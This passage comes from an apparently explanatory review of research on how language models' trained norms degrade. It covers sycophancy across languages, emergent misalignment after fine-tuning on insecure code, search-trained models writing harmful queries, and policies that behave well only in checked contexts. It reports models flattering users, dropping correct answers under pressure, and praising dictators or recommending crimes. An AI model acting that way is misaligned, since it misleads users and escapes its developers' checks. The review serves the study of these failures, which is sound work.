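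All six models favoured agreement more often in languages nearly absent from instruction tuning, such as Lao and Khmer, than in high-resource languages. The difference ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model specialised in Indian languages. It was about as large for dangerous topics as for harmless ones. Covering more languages in training seems to reduce the difference, because Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, which target a wider range of languages, showed almost no difference between high-resource languages and a middle group that includes Hindi and Tamil.

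Shah and colleagues chose this method so that poor writing would not affect the results, but poor comprehension still could. A model that understood neither reply might choose each about half the time, which would look like a rise in sycophancy if it rarely chose the agreeing reply in English. Some models favoured agreement more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics, which is more than guessing would produce, but a reply that echoes the user's words may be easier to predict in a language the model barely knows.

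Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated the two faults by first asking each question without pressure, then objecting to the model's answer. They used 100 questions from each of two datasets in six high-resource languages, and objected in four ways, such as claiming that most people disagreed.

Although Qwen 2.5 7B answered more TruthfulQA questions correctly in English (70%) than in Japanese (60%), it abandoned 64% of its correct answers after an objection in English and only 10% in Japanese. GPT-5.4 mini was more accurate than Qwen and abandoned between 16% and 26% of its correct answers, depending on the language.

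Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in about 65% of trials on the same dataset, but its first answer had been wrong in nearly two thirds of those cases. Pokharel and Agrawal count these changes as deference by a model that lacks knowledge, though some may have been sensible, since the user was right to object. Prompts that made the models reason first, including one that had them reason in English, worked better than prompts that told them to resist pressure.

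Most of these models are small, and Anthropic's larger models appear to lose much less ability between languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists scores of at least 96.6% for Arabic and Hindi, while Yoruba ranges from 87.0% to 98.5% depending on the model. *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages. The model also refused only 0.06% of harmless requests. However, all seven languages are widely used, and the figures cover only single messages.

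Subtler norms can still vary by language. In *One Model, Many Personalities* (2026), hilaryan describes Anthropic's finding that Claude challenges users' assumptions more in English and Russian, and defers more in Arabic. Such a difference could affect whether Claude corrects the antibiotics user, even if refusal rates stay the same.

### Bad examples that spread

Further training can undo a norm even when the training seems unrelated to it, as with the models trained on insecure code described earlier. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o, and called it emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that 6,000 examples were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes. In the main control, Betley's team framed the same flawed code as material for a security course, and most of the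 broader misconduct disappeared.

The Bayes' rule analogy from the last section illustrates Marks and colleagues' explanation of this difference. Suppose a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as an honest one to give a user flawed code without saying so. Three examples then multiply the odds of a malicious character by 1,000. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, both programmers would supply it, so the odds stay the same however many examples there are.

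Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later tested this idea inside the models in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found a pattern of activations, which they call a toxic persona feature, that strongly controls emergent misalignment. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training, so it does not depend on insecure code or on breaking earlier safety training.

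*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found related patterns in a model before any harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the bad examples produced a misalignment rate of 27.7%. Blocking the patterns during training reduced the rate to zero, while adding them to the original model produced rates as high as 45.4%. These rates are specific to the test, since rates of emergent misalignment depend strongly on the questions asked.

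The patterns may come from fiction and other writing about villains. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on invented instructions and responses with the same content did. This may be because a response shows how the assistant behaves, while a story shows how some character behaves.

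Harmful training may not only select a bad character but also damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with controls trained on secure code. When prompted to play different characters, the insecure-code models had less varied internal activations. The misconduct also varies by question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations before the harmful training to partly predict which questions would produce misconduct.

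Small sets of good examples, such as the 80 answers in PALMS, seem to work by making the model more likely to write like one kind of person. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment in a misaligned model. Repair therefore takes little data, but a model that so few examples can repair may be just as easy to misalign again.

### Learning to search

Later training can weaken the norms even when it contains nothing harmful. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen and Llama models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, to answer factual questions by searching. They rewarded the models for answering correctly and using the required format.

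After search training, the models still refused harmful requests about as often as before. Qwen often searched for something harmless instead, such as the legal consequences of a crime. Under a stress test, however, the trained models wrote a series of harmful search queries, and the safety score of their queries was up to 69.6% lower than before training. Even without the stress test, the trained Llama model wrote harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, so checking only refusals would have missed part of the problem.

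Yang and colleagues explain this as a conflict between rewards. A query that closely matches the user's question usually finds the answer best, so training reinforces close matches. For a harmful request, the norm requires avoiding a close match. The usual training objective includes a KL penalty, but this evidently does not guarantee that a norm survives when the new reward conflicts with it.

Their remedy adds a second penalty:

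reward = score on the question − λ × max(0, harmfulness of the query)

The harmfulness term comes from a frozen copy of the original model. It measures how far the activations at the start of a query lie along a direction that distinguishes harmful queries from harmless ones. With λ = 16, this restored safety to about its earlier level with little loss of accuracy.

The training questions were all harmless, but about 10% of Qwen's queries and 14% of Llama's leaned slightly in the harmful direction, so the penalty had something to correct. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. Yang and colleagues tested the remedy only for search, and only against the stress test they used to find the problem, so it may not work as well for other tools or kinds of pressure.

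### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general explanation of why norms are fragile. They argue that a model is "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return it to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, and compares the datasets to springs joined end to end:

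size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same value for every dataset

If the pretraining data is a million times larger than the alignment data, a small amount of new training disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data about a million times as much as it disturbs the fit to the pretraining data.

They tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that training a model back toward its starting point is easier than training it further away. They saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning and trained each on responses from the others. Training an older version to imitate a newer one always produced a higher loss than the reverse, although in one case the difference was tiny (0.1721 versus 0.1719). The earlier versions' responses may have been easier to predict, which would give the same result even if the model had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior.

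The second prediction, rebound, is that a more thoroughly aligned model deteriorates faster. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models trained on more good examples started out better but declined faster, and the decline later slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

This shows that a few bad examples can cancel many good ones, but it is weaker evidence that models return to their pretrained behaviour, because the second round of training itself taught the bad behaviour and a model that starts with a higher score can drop further. The theory also assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, whereas developers train on one after another. If elasticity is real, the content of the later data should still matter. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample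 Selection* (2026) extends the theory to individual examples and argues that those furthest from what the aligned model would write cause the most reversion.

### Do values from documents last longer?

If pretraining is hard to override, values taught in a similar format might last longer. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested this with compassion for animals, which ordinary alignment training hardly covers. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 invented documents, such as institutional reports, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals. An AI judge scored answers to 26 questions about animal welfare:

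| Later training examples | Taught through documents | Taught through questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The table gives little support for the paper's conclusion that document training was more robust. The documents produced a much larger effect at first, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 ordinary examples. By 5,000, the remaining difference was not statistically significant. The scores in the last row are also higher than those above, so ordinary training must have raised them for some reason other than preserving the value.

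Even the initial advantage may not be due to format alone, because the model learned from 5.12 million tokens of documents but only 0.19 million tokens of answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this limitation and the small scale of the study.

The kind of later training may matter more than its amount. In a separate experiment with documents, ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion scores, but reinforcement learning from AI feedback did not. This fits Anthropic's finding that the benefits of document training persisted through reinforcement learning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also cite research in which values from documents survived later fine-tuning, and suggest that the order of training may explain the difference. That research started from base models, while their own comparison added documents to a model already trained as an assistant.

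### One policy in training, another elsewhere

Training can also leave a norm intact where developers look for it and weaken it elsewhere. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models that show how. A conditional policy behaves differently in different contexts, and a model can act as a mixture of several:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

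The weights w are the probabilities that the model follows each policy. Reinforcement learning may change these weights without changing the policies themselves.

In the simplest experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions labelled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. At first, the model chose each character about half the time. Reinforcement learning on A questions made it choose Alice almost every time. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B had the opposite effect.

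In a version with years as labels, regular updates did not solve the problem. Each policy answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Training the model on 2025 questions made it answer those, and further training on 2026 questions made it answer those too, but it still refused every question labelled 2027.

Barzdukas and colleagues stress that their models are artificial. No policy in these mixtures answered every question, so the models had no generally good policy to select. A real model might well have one, but training would not necessarily favour it. In their mathematical analysis, the score that determines a policy's weight grows at the rate

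w × (the policy's reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives weight 0.5 to a policy of correcting false beliefs only in English, 0.3 to correcting them in every language, and 0.2 to never correcting them. If all the training prompts are in English, the first two policies get a reward of 1 and the third gets 0, so the average is 0.8. The policies' scores initially change at rates of 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The English-only policy's score rises fastest because it started with the most weight. Once the third policy has disappeared, the model always corrects the antibiotics user in English but does so less than 38% of the time in Swahili. Including Swahili prompts in the training would give the English-only policy a lower reward than the policy that corrects users in every language.
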